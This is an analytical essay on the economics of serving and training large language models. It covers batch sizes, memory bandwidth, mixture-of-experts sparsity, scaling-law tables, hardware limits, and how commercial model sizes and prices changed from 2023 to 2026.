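| Requests at once | Cost, 500,000-token requests | Speed (tokens a second) | Cost, 10,000-token requests | Speed (tokens a second) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | $61 | 108 | $55 | 121 |
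| 87 | $12.50 | 60 | $6.40 | 119 |
| 1,000 | does not fit | – | $0.79 | 83 |

With long requests, memory fills up before the savings run out. With short ones, the cost falls seventyfold, until arithmetic takes longer than reading the parameters. Beyond that point a written token costs the same as one read, and counting FLOP gives the right answer again. (With fewer than about ten requests, a sparse model leaves some of its parameters unread, so this simple calculation no longer applies.)

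Reiner Pope, who runs the chip company MatX and used to work on Google's AI chips, gives a rule for the batch size at which that happens in a 2026 lecture, Dwarkesh Podcast's *Reiner Pope*. Ignoring the cache, the time to read all the parameters equals the time for the arithmetic when

b ≈ 300 × (total parameters / active parameters)

The 300 is the number of multiplications the chip can do in the time it takes to read one parameter. For a sparsity ratio of 8 to 1, the rule gives 2,400 requests. Drafting lowers that number because each request then supplies several tokens per step. With three tokens per step, the number in the table is about 800. Pope adds that companies generally run two or three times the minimum because real systems fall short of the ideal.

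Ma and Patterson expect memory to fall further behind arithmetic. They report that between 2012 and 2022, the 64-bit arithmetic speed of NVIDIA's chips rose 80-fold and their memory bandwidth 17-fold. Pope considers the ratio of arithmetic speed to bandwidth fairly stable, and at 8 bits it stayed close to 300 from the H100 to the GB300. The newest hardware fits Ma and Patterson's view better, at least at 4 bits. According to vLLM (2026), a project that develops serving software, NVIDIA's Vera Rubin rack has five times the 4-bit arithmetic speed of the GB200 rack, which preceded the GB300, but only about 2.4 times the bandwidth. A model on the Vera Rubin rack would therefore need about twice as many simultaneous requests as on the GB200 rack to make full use of the arithmetic speed.

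Pope estimates that one system needs traffic of about 128,000 written tokens a second to fill its batches, which he estimates is a thousandth of the worldwide traffic of Google's Gemini models. The developer with ten million users, each going through 10,000 tokens a day, averages 1.2 million tokens a second. The developer with 300 analysts, each going through 100,000 tokens a day, averages about 350, even counting their prompts. The smaller developer would use roughly 0.3% of what a system with full batches can produce, but would pay for the whole system unless it could share the chips with other work.

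Measured costs follow the same pattern. SemiAnalysis' *GB200 NVL72 vs B200 on DeepSeek R1 670B* gives results from May 2026 for a sparse DeepSeek model with 671 billion parameters, using prompts and replies of about 1,000 tokens each. On chips in a GB200 rack, a million tokens of prompts and replies combined cost $10.12 with four requests at once, $0.53 with 180, $0.08 with 2,253 and $0.04 with 16,130. Most of the saving came by about 2,000 requests, the same order of magnitude as Pope's rule suggests.

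The same test suggests that Nesov's estimate of the cost of reading is too low. In the busiest run, twelve chips did all the reading, at about 19,500 tokens a second each. The model has 37 billion active parameters, so the chips reached roughly 30% of their theoretical 8-bit speed, or about 15% of their 4-bit speed. Nesov assumes 60%. If the chips running his model reached only 30%, reading would cost about $1.60 per million tokens instead of $0.79.

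Small models also cost more per token when requests are infrequent. In *Beyond Per-Token Pricing*, Patil (2026) ran three models with 8 to 47 billion parameters on one or two H100s and varied how often requests arrived. Mixtral 8x7B, the largest of the three, cost $15.25 per million output tokens at one request a second and $0.87 at 25 a second on the same chips. Each request used 768 tokens, including the prompt and reply. At that length, the 300 analysts would send a little over one request a second during an eight-hour working day, which is close to the expensive end of the range.

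### Paying for speed

A company can also choose a small batch. The chips then have fewer caches to read and less arithmetic to do in each step, so every user gets tokens sooner, but fewer users share the cost of reading the parameters. When Pope gave his lecture, some coding products offered a fast mode with 2.5 times the speed at six times the price, a tradeoff he explains mainly by batch size.

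In the latest benchmark results, handling more requests at once greatly raised a system's total output but slowed the service each user got. Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026) reports figures that the industry group MLCommons published in November for the Vera Rubin rack. Each user got 161 tokens a second when the rack handled five requests at once and 32 when it handled 1,536, but total output was 61 times as high with the larger batch. The slowest tenth of requests waited at least 0.2 seconds for their first token in the small batch and more than 9 seconds in the large one.

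Shrinking the batch increases speed only up to a point, because the chips still have to read the parameters once per step. Pope told the Dwarkesh Podcast that a very slow mode wouldn't be much cheaper than an ordinary one. Once the batch is large, almost all the cost comes from each user's own cache and arithmetic, which users can't share.

Adding chips also increases speed, because each chip then has fewer parameters to read. But the chips have to exchange results several times in every layer, and the delays grow as chips are added. In Erdil's model, Llama 3.1 405B reaches its top speed of 122 tokens a second on 48 H100s, only twice the speed of the eight-chip arrangement at $1.31. He also finds that the highest practical speed of a dense model falls with roughly the square root of its size, so a model four times larger generates tokens about half as fast.

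Erdil could match the speeds that companies offer only by assuming that customers care a great deal about speed. In his model, the value of a token rises with about the cube of the speed, so customers would pay about eight times as much for tokens that arrive twice as fast. A company serving such customers has a strong reason to avoid very large batches and very large models, even where they would lower the cost or improve the answers.

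### How much model one system can hold

Speed also depends on how many chips can work as one machine, called a scale-up system, which requires fast links between them. Eight H100s form one such system, as do the 72 chips in a GB300 rack. The links matter especially for sparse models, which store different parameters on different chips and must send each token to the chips that hold the parameters it needs. SemiAnalysis counts about 120 such exchanges for each pass through the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. A chip in a GB200 rack can send 900 gigabytes a second to the others in the rack, while a chip of the same generation in an eight-chip server can send only 50 to other servers.

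A model too large for one system can run on several in a chain, each holding some of the layers. A token passes through each system in turn, so the times to read the parameters add up. Nesov uses this total time to estimate the largest model that each kind of hardware can serve at a tolerable speed. He sets a target of 80 tokens a second per user, or one step every 37.5 milliseconds at three tokens per step, and assumes that parameters fill half the memory. The table applies his method with parameters stored at 8 bits. Storing them at 4 bits would double the model sizes.

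| System | Memory | Time to read all of it | Longest chain that meets the target | Largest model (total parameters) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 server, 8 chips | 0.64 terabytes | 20 ms | 2 | 0.64 trillion |
| GB200 rack, 72 chips | 14 terabytes | 24 ms | 2 | 14 trillion |
| GB300 rack, 72 chips | 20 terabytes | 36 ms | 1 | 10 trillion |
| Google TPU 8i pod | 295 terabytes | 33 ms | 1 | about 150 trillion |

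Moving from eight chips to 72 raised the limit about twentyfold. The GB300 has more memory than the GB200 but the same bandwidth, so reading all of its memory takes longer and its limit is slightly lower. All the figures are upper bounds because they leave out network delays and the time spent on arithmetic.

Google has long linked together far more of its TPUs, the AI chips it designs, than NVIDIA has linked GPUs. Comparing memory alone overstates that advantage for sparse models, because the chips in earlier TPU pods form a three-dimensional grid, and a message may have to pass through several chips to reach its destination. The TPU 8i, which Nesov expects Google to finish deploying in 2027, moves away from that layout.

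Pope argues that memory capacity is not what limits model size, because chains of racks can hold almost any number of parameters and a few extra links add only milliseconds of delay. He thinks the main benefit of a larger system is that more chips read the parameters at the same time. Chaining does not reduce the memory each chip needs for KV caches, because every system in the chain needs its own batch to stay busy.

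The two accounts differ less in practice than they seem to, because Nesov's limit also comes from reading time. The limit is also soft. DeepSeek has served a sparse model by spreading its parameters over many eight-chip servers, which Nesov's method rules out for the largest models. SemiAnalysis's comparison shows that eight-chip servers are competitive when users accept slower output. Chips in a 72-chip rack produced only 1.15 times as much as chips in eight-chip servers at 25 tokens a second per user, but 4.4 times as much at 125. Large systems therefore matter most to a developer that needs both low cost and fairly fast answers.

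A developer with only H100 servers would need a chain of about 32 of them to run Nesov's 10-trillion-parameter model. Each step would take about a third of a second, and each user would get about nine tokens a second, before counting any delay between servers. Paying more would not get customers 60 tokens a second from that hardware. A GB300 rack runs the model fast enough, so the limit becomes what customers will pay. The price is $12.50 per million tokens if the rack is full, or $61 if it has only ten long requests. A company selling a chat service would probably find nine tokens a second too slow at any price, but an agency using the model to analyse documents overnight might not mind.

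## What sparse models save in training and in serving

Sparse models can save compute in both training and serving, though people often explain their appeal by the low cost of serving them. The 2N rule for serving and the 6ND rule for training both count only active parameters. By these rules, a model that has 10 trillion parameters but uses only 1.3 trillion for each token needs as little arithmetic per token as a dense model with 1.3 trillion. A government with a few hundred users would have little reason to build a sparse model for the serving savings alone, but it could also save compute in training.

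### How a token reaches its experts

A language model passes each token through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention step and a feed-forward network, which processes each token separately. In a dense model, every token goes through the same feed-forward network in a given layer. A mixture-of-experts model replaces that network with many networks, called experts, and sends each token to only a few of them.

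*Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal* (Sarkar, Tang and Zha, 2026) describes a typical design. At each layer, the token is a list of numbers. A small component called the router multiplies that list by its own parameters to get a score for each expert, and selects the k experts with the highest scores. Only those experts process the token. The layer adds up their outputs, weighted by score, and passes the result to the next layer, which has its own router and experts. One further expert, the shared expert, processes every token. Routers can send too many tokens to a few experts, which makes training unstable. To prevent this, Sarkar and colleagues add a small bias to each expert's score and adjust it after every training step so that underused experts are selected more often.

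Zoubeirou a Mayaki (2026), in *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers*, writes the number of active parameters as

active parameters = layers × (attention parameters per layer + k × parameters per expert)

Replacing k with the number of experts in a layer gives the total. Adding experts therefore makes the model larger without changing the arithmetic for each token. The *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes one example, a model from a South Korean government project. It has 256 experts per layer, up from 192 in the previous version, but still has 33 billion active parameters.

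For each token, a sparse model uses a smaller share of its experts than of its parameters, because every token also needs the attention parameters. Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, uses 16 of its 896 experts for each token, or one in 56, according to *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026). But it uses 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion parameters, or one in 27.

Ratios of this size are now typical. Artificial Analysis' *大型开放权重 AI 模型比较(>150B)* ranks large open-weight models and lists the total and active parameters of each. The top eleven have sparsity ratios between 18:1 and 35:1, with a median of 22:1. Mistral Large 4, a French model from October 2026, has a ratio of 20:1, based on figures in *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk', a 1-trillion parameter text output model* (Franzen, 2026).

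| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Sparsity ratio | Inactive share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | 27 to 1 | 96.3% |
| Qwen3.8 | 2.4 trillion | 95 billion | 25 to 1 | 96.0% |
| Mistral Large 4 | 1 trillion | 49 billion | 20 to 1 | 95.1% |
| GLM-5.3 | 753 billion | 40 billion | 19 to 1 | 94.7% |
| A.X K2 | 688 billion | 33 billion | 21 to 1 | 95.2% |
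| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 552 billion | 16 billion | 35 to 1 | 97.1% |

### The gain in training

In *Parameters vs FLOPs* (2025), Abnar, Shah and colleagues, most of them at Apple, tested whether sparsity helps when the training budget is fixed. They trained models of many sizes and sparsity levels, and fitted a surface that gives the loss for each combination at a given number of training FLOP. At every budget they tried, sparser models reached a lower loss, and the gain didn't shrink as budgets grew. The best sparse model had more total parameters than the best dense one, but fewer active parameters. More total parameters let the model store more of what it learns, and fewer active ones let the developer train on more text with the same compute.

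Sarkar and colleagues, at Amazon, found the same trends in about 150 training runs of their own. They extended the familiar loss formula to

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β + c/(1−S)^λ + j/((1−S)^δ · N^γ · G^η)

N is now the total number of parameters, S is the inactive share, and G measures how finely the designer has split the experts. The two new terms penalize sparsity, because a model of a given total size performs worse when fewer of its parameters are active. However, training compute is now 6(1−S)ND, so a higher S allows a larger N and D for the same compute. The table shows the best model for 3.3 × 10²¹ FLOP at four levels of sparsity, calculated with Sarkar and colleagues' constants and G = 4. The last column gives the training compute that a 2-to-1 model would need to reach the same loss.

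| Sparsity ratio | Total parameters | Active parameters | Training tokens | Loss | Compute for a 2-to-1 model to match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 to 1 | 5.9 billion | 2.9 billion | 190 billion | 1.73 | 1× |
| 8 to 1 | 15 billion | 1.9 billion | 280 billion | 1.66 | 2.3× |
| 25 to 1 | 35 billion | 1.4 billion | 390 billion | 1.62 | 3.8× |
| 67 to 1 | 73 billion | 1.1 billion | 500 billion | 1.60 | 5× |

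The multiples are approximate, because the budget is about four times that of the largest run the formula is based on, and few of those runs had ratios as low as 2 to 1. The multiples are still large, and a developer with no customers gets the same gain from the same training budget as one with customers.

Developers that are short of text will benefit less from sparsity, because the sparsest model in the table needs more than two and a half times as much text as the least sparse. The benefit also depends on whether total parameters are limited. Abnar and colleagues found that when they held the total fixed, the loss was lowest at an intermediate sparsity, because beyond that point the model had too few active parameters.

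Sparse models also do worse on some tasks than their loss suggests. On most of Abnar and colleagues' tests, models with the same loss did about equally well whatever their sparsity, but on reading comprehension, where a model answers questions about a passage, the sparser models did worse. Abnar and colleagues suspect that these models do too little computation per token, though they say this needs further analysis. Reasoning step by step helped sparse models more than dense ones with a similar number of active parameters, which fits that explanation.

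*Optimal Sparsity of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models for Reasoning Tasks* (Nakamura, Ishikawa and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern. Among models with identical training loss, those with more active compute reasoned more accurately, while performance on tasks that relied on memorised facts improved with more parameters. A developer that cares most about reasoning may therefore want a less sparse model than the loss formula indicates, or may let a sparse model reason for longer. Longer reasoning adds far more to the bill of a company with ten million users than to that of an agency with 300, so this finding gives the agency no special reason to avoid sparsity.

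### What a training cluster allows

A FLOP budget counts every FLOP equally, but a very sparse model uses chips less efficiently, so each FLOP takes longer. Sending tokens between the chips that hold different experts takes time. Each expert also receives only a few tokens at a time, and chips handle many small multiplications less efficiently than a few big ones. *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* (a 2026 survey) notes that once each expert gets too few tokens, saving FLOPs no longer saves time.

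Sarkar and colleagues' method, MOSAIC, takes this into account by combining their loss formula with a model of how much useful computation a given cluster can do for each design. When the only constraint was a compute budget of 3.3 × 10²¹ FLOP, the best design was at the edge of the tested range, with 98.5% of parameters inactive. They then replaced the budget with five days on a real cluster of 32 NVIDIA B200 chips. Above 96% inactive, the cluster could not do the prescribed amount of training in time. The best design was now inside the tested range, and its predicted loss was 0.031 nats lower than that of the 98.5% design on the same cluster. (A nat is the unit of loss when the logarithm is natural.) This difference is about the same as the predicted gap between Gopher and Chinchilla.

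The calculation covers only training, so the limit it finds does not reflect serving. That limit is also not a reason to build dense models. MOSAIC's best model for a cluster of 256 chips running for 20 days had 14.5 billion active parameters and 95.6% of its parameters inactive, a ratio of total to active parameters of about 23 to 1. When Sarkar and colleagues varied the cluster size and training time, the best inactive share stayed between about 91.5% and 96.3%, or ratios of about 12 to 1 and 27 to 1. Nine of the eleven leading open-weight models fall within that range.

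The match could be partly luck. The 256-chip case uses about 150 times as much compute as the largest run on which the loss formula is based, and the hardware model seems to overstate how much sparsity reduces efficiency. Sarkar and colleagues tested the hardware model by training four of the recommended designs. It ranked their efficiency correctly, but it predicted that the sparsest would use its chips 60% as efficiently as the best of the four, and the measured figure was 84%. If sparsity reduces efficiency less than predicted, the best design would be sparser. Linking more chips together should also favor sparser designs, since these experiments used servers of only eight chips.

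The developers of A.X K2 also started from a limit on training compute. They estimated how much compute 512 B200 chips could provide in about 70 days, then used scaling results for sparse models to choose a design within that budget. They cite serving as a reason for other choices, such as the number of attention heads.

### How much memory each request needs

Serving a sparse model to one user is simple, because the chips read only the experts that the current token needs. With several users, they read every expert that any of the requests needs. Park, Jeun and colleagues (2026), in *SlimWise*, give the expected number of different experts in a layer if each token picks its experts at random:

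different experts = m × [1 − (1 − k/m)^b]

Here m is the number of experts, k is the number each token uses, and b is the number of requests in the batch. For the model with 10 trillion total and 1.3 trillion active parameters, suppose for simplicity that all the parameters belong to experts, so each request uses a random 13% of them. Eight requests then use about 67% of the parameters, and 87 requests use nearly all of them.

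A dense model with 1.3 trillion parameters does the same arithmetic per token but is weaker. For a fairer comparison, *The qs Inequality* (2026), by Adhinarayanan and Jayasena of the chip company AMD, estimates how large a dense model must be to match a sparse one. They start from an older experiment in which a sparse model with 1.3 billion active parameters reached a loss of 2.12 and a dense model with 1.3 billion parameters reached 2.34. By Kaplan and colleagues' scaling law, the dense model would have to be 3.7 times larger to match the sparse one. A second pair of models gives a multiple of 5.3. The last column of the table assumes a multiple of four.

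| Requests in the batch | Sparse, 10 trillion total and 1.3 trillion active | Dense, 1.3 trillion | Dense, 5.2 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,300 GB | 1,300 GB | 5,200 GB |
| 8 | 840 GB | 163 GB | 650 GB |
| 87 | 115 GB | 15 GB | 60 GB |

The figures are gigabytes of parameters read per request at each generation step, assuming one byte per parameter. They exclude the KV cache and the drafting of several tokens at once. Going from one request to eight cuts the dense models' reading per request by 88%, but the sparse model's by only 35%, because different requests mostly use different experts. At 87 requests, the requests share experts much more, but the sparse model still reads nearly eight times as much per request as the dense model of equal active size.

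Measurements broadly support the formula. It predicts that a batch of 64 will need 87% of the experts in a model that uses 8 of 256. Park and colleagues measured a lower share in one such model, about 75%, because some experts are used more often than others. *XShare* (2026) reports 95% at the same batch size. *Opportunistic Expert Activation* (2025) finds that at moderate batch sizes, the time a sparse layer takes grows roughly in line with the number of different experts it reads.

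When a model serves a single request, the amount of memory read predicts the time taken less well. *Why Speculative Decoding Works Better Than Predicted on Sparse MoE Models* (2026) compares ordinary steps with steps that check several drafted tokens and so need more experts. Checking the drafted tokens added less time than the extra memory reads implied, especially in models with many small experts.

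In a test on small devices, a sparse model was also only moderately slower than a dense one of equal active size. *Does Mixture-of-Experts Actually Help Inference on Consumer and Edge Hardware?* (2026) compares a model with 7 billion total and about 1 billion active parameters with a dense model of about 1 billion. The sparse model was about 10% slower on a laptop chip and 31% slower on a small low-power computer. These gaps are much closer to what one would expect if cost depended on active parameters, although the paper concludes that it depends on total parameters. A dense model with 7 billion parameters would have to read several times as much memory per token.

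### Whether full batches favour dense models

In batches of more than about five requests, the dense model of equal quality reads less from memory than the sparse one. Adhinarayanan and Jayasena give a rule for this: the dense model reads less when q × s is below 1, where q is the dense model's size as a multiple of the sparse model's active parameters and s is the share of experts each token uses. Here 4 × 0.13 is 0.52, so the dense model reads about half as much. The rule assumes that a batch uses every expert, so it doesn't apply to a single request. A smaller dense model also leaves more memory for KV caches, so it can serve more requests at once. In their simulations, a dense model as good as DeepSeek-V3 generates 4.5 times as many tokens on the same hardware when each request is 128,000 tokens long. They suggest treating sparsity mainly as a way to save on training, and say developers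 might distil sparse models into dense ones for serving.

If they are right, the common explanation is backwards, but their comparison covers only writing. A dense model with 5.2 trillion parameters needs four times as much arithmetic as the sparse model for every prompt token. Assuming the same KV cache per request, a GB300 rack would have room for 128 requests of 500,000 tokens with the dense model instead of 87, and writing would cost about a third less. If writing makes up 62% to 87% of the sparse model's serving cost, the dense model's total serving cost would still be 11% to 94% higher. This result depends on the multiple of four, which comes from small models with far more extreme sparsity. With a multiple of two, the dense model's total would be between 24% lower and 12% higher. Serving costs alone therefore don't clearly favour either design for a company with full batches.

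A company can also make a sparse model cheaper to serve after training it. Park and colleagues used the full model to process the prompt, then removed half of its experts to generate the reply. After a little extra training, the reduced model generated up to 1.81 times as many tokens with little loss of accuracy.

### What depends on having many users

Suppose the 300 analysts use the sparse 10-trillion-parameter model for short requests, each with a reply of about 400 tokens, and only about four requests run at once. The chips would read about 1,070 gigabytes of parameters per request, compared with 1,300 for the dense model of equal quality. Having few users therefore doesn't make the sparse model the worse choice, but more than 40% of a GB300 rack's memory would hold parameters that any given token doesn't use.

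That memory costs little compared with training. At $3.30 per chip-hour, a GB300 rack costs about $2.1 million a year. Training the model on just 20 tokens per active parameter would take 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which would cost about $60 million at the same price if the chips reached 60% of their theoretical speed. A.X K2, a smaller model, would fit in the memory of five of the 512 chips that trained it if stored at one byte per parameter. For a developer with few users, the training budget should determine how sparse the model is, and that budget favours sparsity.

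A company with many users can add experts at little cost per token, as long as they fit in memory, because the chips read only 10 gigabytes of parameters per request when they handle 1,000 short requests at once. It also saves more from having few active parameters, because the ten million users go through 100 billion tokens a day. Heavy use therefore gives a company reason to make its model somewhat sparser than is best for training. The effect may be modest, since most leading open-weight models have ratios that would be best for training alone by Sarkar and colleagues' method.

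## How commercial model sizes changed from 2023 to 2026

The largest commercial models grew until 2023, shrank for about two years and then grew again. If serving costs determine model size, they should help explain both reversals. The evidence is uneven because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't publish the sizes of their main models. The table separates the sizes that developers have disclosed from those that outsiders have estimated.

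| Model | Date | Total parameters | Basis for the size | Price per million output tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 1.8 trillion | Leak | $60 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | about 200 billion | Estimate | $10 by late 2024 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | about 400 billion | Estimate | $15 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 405 billion | Disclosed | Free to download |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | Unknown | – | $150 |
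| Llama 4 Behemoth | April 2025 (announced) | nearly 2 trillion | Disclosed | Never on sale |
| Claude Mythos 5 | June 2026 | about 10 trillion | Guess | $50 |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 2.8 trillion | Disclosed | $15 |

### The shrinkage after GPT-4

The two estimates for 2024 come from *Frontier language models have become much smaller* (Erdil, 2024), which starts with open-weight models, whose sizes are public. The best at the time were Mistral Large 2, with 123 billion parameters, and Llama 3.3 70B, and both outperformed the original GPT-4 on benchmarks overall. A developer could therefore beat GPT-4 with a model less than a tenth of its size.

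He then compared the prices of OpenAI's models and their speeds per user. GPT-4 Turbo, an intermediate model, cost $30 per million output tokens and ran at 55 tokens a second at most. GPT-4o cost $10 and ran at 100 to 150. Finally, he calculated how fast and how cheaply a company could serve GPT-4 and scaled-down versions of it on H200 chips at $3 an hour. GPT-4o had to be about an eighth of GPT-4's size, or about 200 billion parameters, to run comfortably above 100 tokens a second and leave OpenAI a plausible markup. Erdil says this estimate could easily be off by a factor of two.

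The price is the weaker half of this inference because it requires a guess at the markup. Anthropic charged $15 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and served it at about 60 tokens a second. Erdil notes that a very well-optimised system might have served the original GPT-4 at that speed and price and still broken even. He estimated that Sonnet had 400 billion parameters largely because he assumed Anthropic charged well above cost.

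A model's price can also change a lot while the model stays the same. Willison (2026), a programmer who tracks model prices, notes that OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna by 80% in a single day in July 2026. OpenAI credited engineering improvements, but these had lowered its serving costs by only 20%. Speed is a better clue to a model's size because markup doesn't affect how fast a chip can read the model, though newer hardware does.

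Erdil gives four causes for the shrinkage. The first is the surge in demand after ChatGPT and GPT-4, which made it worthwhile to overtrain small models and to distil large ones. Meta, for example, says it trained Llama 3 70B on about 15 trillion tokens, compared with 2 trillion for Llama 2 70B, which is the same size. The second is the move from Kaplan's advice on model size to Chinchilla's. The third is reasoning, because a model that writes ten hidden tokens for every one the user sees has to write them cheaply and fast. The fourth is synthetic data, text that a model writes for use in training, because a developer can use extra compute to produce better text rather than train a larger model.

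Only the first of these is customer demand, although reasoning also makes cheap tokens more valuable. The move to following Chinchilla's advice probably explains little of the drop in size from GPT-4. The leaked description of GPT-4 that SemiAnalysis published in 2023 lists 280 billion active parameters and 13 trillion training tokens, or about 46 tokens per active parameter, which is already above the Chinchilla ratio.

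Overtraining can't explain the whole drop either. By the loss formula, a model an eighth of the compute-optimal size would need at least a hundred times the training compute to reach the same loss. If GPT-4 was close to compute-optimal, OpenAI must have had other ways to make a much smaller model better. Erdil thinks GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were probably distilled from larger models. Better data and training methods must have helped too. Companies shrank their models because demand was heavy, and these improvements determined how small the models could get.

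### Large models that did not sell in 2025

OpenAI tried a larger model again in February 2025 with GPT-4.5, which it called its largest yet without giving a size. It charged $75 per million input tokens and $150 per million output tokens, or 30 and 15 times GPT-4o's prices. OpenAI said at launch that it had not decided whether to keep offering the model through its API, which other companies' software uses to send requests. In April, it told developers that it would withdraw GPT-4.5 from the API in July because the new GPT-4.1 did as well or better on many tasks at a much lower cost.

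GPT-4.5 seems to have been too expensive to serve, but it also had trouble justifying any premium. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* quotes Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, who believes OpenAI found GPT-4.5 worse at coding than Claude 3.6 Sonnet. Anthropic sold that model for $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, and few programmers will pay ten times as much for worse code.

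GPT-5 followed in August at $1.25 and $10. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used less compute to pretrain GPT-5 than it used to pretrain GPT-4.5, Transformer reports. Pretraining is the initial training on a huge body of text, before the developer teaches the model to follow instructions and to reason. Earlier GPT models had each used roughly a hundred times as much compute as the one before, and GPT-5 would have needed 10²⁷ FLOP to continue that trend.

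Serving costs alone don't explain a fall in training compute, because a smaller model needs more training to reach the same quality. Something else must have made pretraining less attractive in 2025, and two explanations are well supported.

One reason is a shortage of chips. You estimates that OpenAI had around 500,000 chips at the start of 2025, and that a training run of 10²⁷ FLOP would have needed at least 200,000 of them and probably more. OpenAI would have had to tie up about half its chips for three months, while also needing chips for customers and experiments. One estimate puts serving at 44% of the company's compute. Serving was therefore part of the constraint, since a very large model would have taken chips away from customers during training and again with every token it generated.

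The other explanation is that reasoning training offered a better return than building larger models. Companies found that training an already pretrained model to reason produced comparable gains for a tiny fraction of the cost. OpenAI could have waited a year and released a larger model, but it was under pressure to release something better that summer, and reasoning training made that possible.

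The experience of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, suggests that chips weren't the only problem. Its Colossus data centre was thought to be the only single site big enough for a training run of 10²⁷ FLOP, and Transformer describes its Grok 4 as pretrained on more data than any earlier model. Yet evaluators did not find Grok 4 much better than GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4. Some observers blame weaker training methods. If they are right, even a company with plenty of chips had good reason to improve its methods before building a larger model.

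Companies also used large models to train smaller ones. In April 2025, Meta announced its Llama 4 family, including Behemoth, a sparse model with nearly 2 trillion total parameters and 288 billion active ones. Behemoth was still in training, but Meta had already used it to train Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion total parameters and 17 billion active ones. Maverick therefore needs about a seventeenth as much arithmetic per token as Behemoth. Meta released Maverick but never released Behemoth.

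Behemoth shows that the largest model a company trains can be several times the size of the largest one it offers. It is weaker evidence that serving costs keep large models off the market. *The Wall Street Journal* reported in May 2025 that Meta had postponed Behemoth's release because its engineers were struggling to improve the model enough. Meta also gave its Llama models away, so other companies would have paid much of the cost of serving Behemoth.

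### The return of very large models in 2026

Kimi K3 is the strongest evidence that models have grown again, because its developer, Moonshot AI, disclosed its size. It has 2.8 trillion parameters, about seven times as many as Llama 3.1 405B. But it uses only 104 billion of them for each token, about a quarter as many as the Llama model, which is dense and so uses all of its parameters. Judging by these two models, open-weight models now need far more memory than in 2024 but less arithmetic per token.

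Among companies that keep model sizes secret, the change became visible with Anthropic's Mythos models. WaveSpeed's *Claude Mythos API Pricing* quotes a leaked draft of Anthropic's announcement, which called the model "very expensive for us to serve". In April 2026, Anthropic offered Mythos Preview to selected organisations at $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens, five times the price of Claude Opus 4.6, then its best generally available model. In June, it launched Mythos 5 for selected customers and Claude Fable 5, a version for everyone else, both at $10 and $50.

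Anthropic limited the release partly because of cost and partly because it was worried that Mythos would help people carry out cyberattacks. Dianne Na Penn, who leads product management for Anthropic's research, told Fortune that the timing of Fable 5 was "very much due to" greater confidence in its safeguards (*Anthropic releases its first Mythos model to the public*, 2026). The delay between April and June therefore can't be used to measure how hard the model was to serve.

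Anthropic's later rationing of Fable 5 is more informative. The company originally planned to drop the model from monthly subscriptions after an introductory period and sell it only by the token, because it wasn't sure it had enough computing capacity. It postponed the change several times. From July 20, it permanently included Fable 5 in its more expensive plans, for up to half of a subscriber's usage limit, while customers on the $20 plan had to buy usage separately. Willison attributes the reversal mainly to competition from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Limited capacity determined who could use the large model and how much, but Anthropic kept selling it.

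Prices have fallen since then, fastest for input that the company has already processed and stored. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that in September Fable 5.1 kept the price of $10 for input and $50 for output but cut the charge for this cached input by 75%. Anthropic's *Claude Model Pricing* (2026) lists the cached charge at $0.25 per million tokens, down from $1. Anthropic cut the main price in November, and its *Claude Fable 5.2* lists $8 for input, $40 for output and $0.20 for cached input. OpenAI charges the same input and output prices for GPT-6.2 Astra. Google launched Gemini 4 Carbon at $2 for input and $10 for output, with the price due to double on December 1.

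OpenAI's and Anthropic's best models now cost customers less per token than GPT-4 did in 2023, and about a quarter as much as GPT-4.5 did. If Nesov's guess about Mythos 5 is right, Anthropic is charging these prices for models more than five times GPT-4's reported size.

### The argument from margins

Nesov argues that models of this size are also very profitable to serve. He estimates that a 10-trillion-parameter model costs $0.79 to process a million input tokens and $12.50 to generate a million output tokens. He assumes that 98% of tokens are input, and that 80% to 95% of those come from the cache at a tenth of the usual price. At Anthropic's prices for Mythos 5, a million tokens would then bring in an average of $2.40 to $3.70 and cost $0.29 to $0.41 to serve, leaving 88% to 89% of revenue as gross margin.

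Nesov estimates a margin of 83% to 84% for Claude Opus 4.8, which is half the price of the larger model and which he guesses has 3 trillion total parameters and 650 billion active ones. On these numbers, the larger model earns more per dollar of chip time, so even a company short of chips would do well to serve it to anyone willing to pay. Nesov sees a place for overtrained and distilled models in the cheaper tiers, but he sees no technical or economic reason to avoid serving the largest models, and he expects this to hold for much larger ones. He estimates that a 240-trillion-parameter model would earn a 70% margin at prices of $14 and $70 on the hardware he forecasts for 2028.

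These sizes are guesses, and margins can't confirm them because models of quite different sizes can produce similar margins. SemiAnalysis put Anthropic's API margin above 85% in July 2026, which fits Nesov's figures. But when Nesov assumed a smaller Opus 4.8, with 400 billion active parameters, the margin rose only to between 87% and 89%, which also fits.

His conclusion also depends on prices and chip costs, both of which have changed. The table shows his calculation repeated with Fable 5.2's prices and with higher costs, assuming that Fable 5.2 is the same size as his version of Mythos 5.

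| Costs | Gross margin at Mythos 5's prices | Gross margin at Fable 5.2's prices |
|---|---|---|
| Nesov's estimates | 88–89% | 79–84% |
| Twice as high | 76–78% | 58–68% |
| Four times as high | 52–57% | 16–36% |

Serving costs could plausibly double. The chips in SemiAnalysis's busiest benchmark run reached about half the efficiency that Nesov assumes for reading, and a KV cache as large as Llama 3.1 405B's would double the cost of writing. The last row shows the effect of a chip shortage. Nesov reports that SpaceX has sold computing capacity to Anthropic and Google at 2.6 to 4 times the normal long-term price. At the top of that range, serving a 10-trillion-parameter model at Fable 5.2's prices would leave little money for training the next model.

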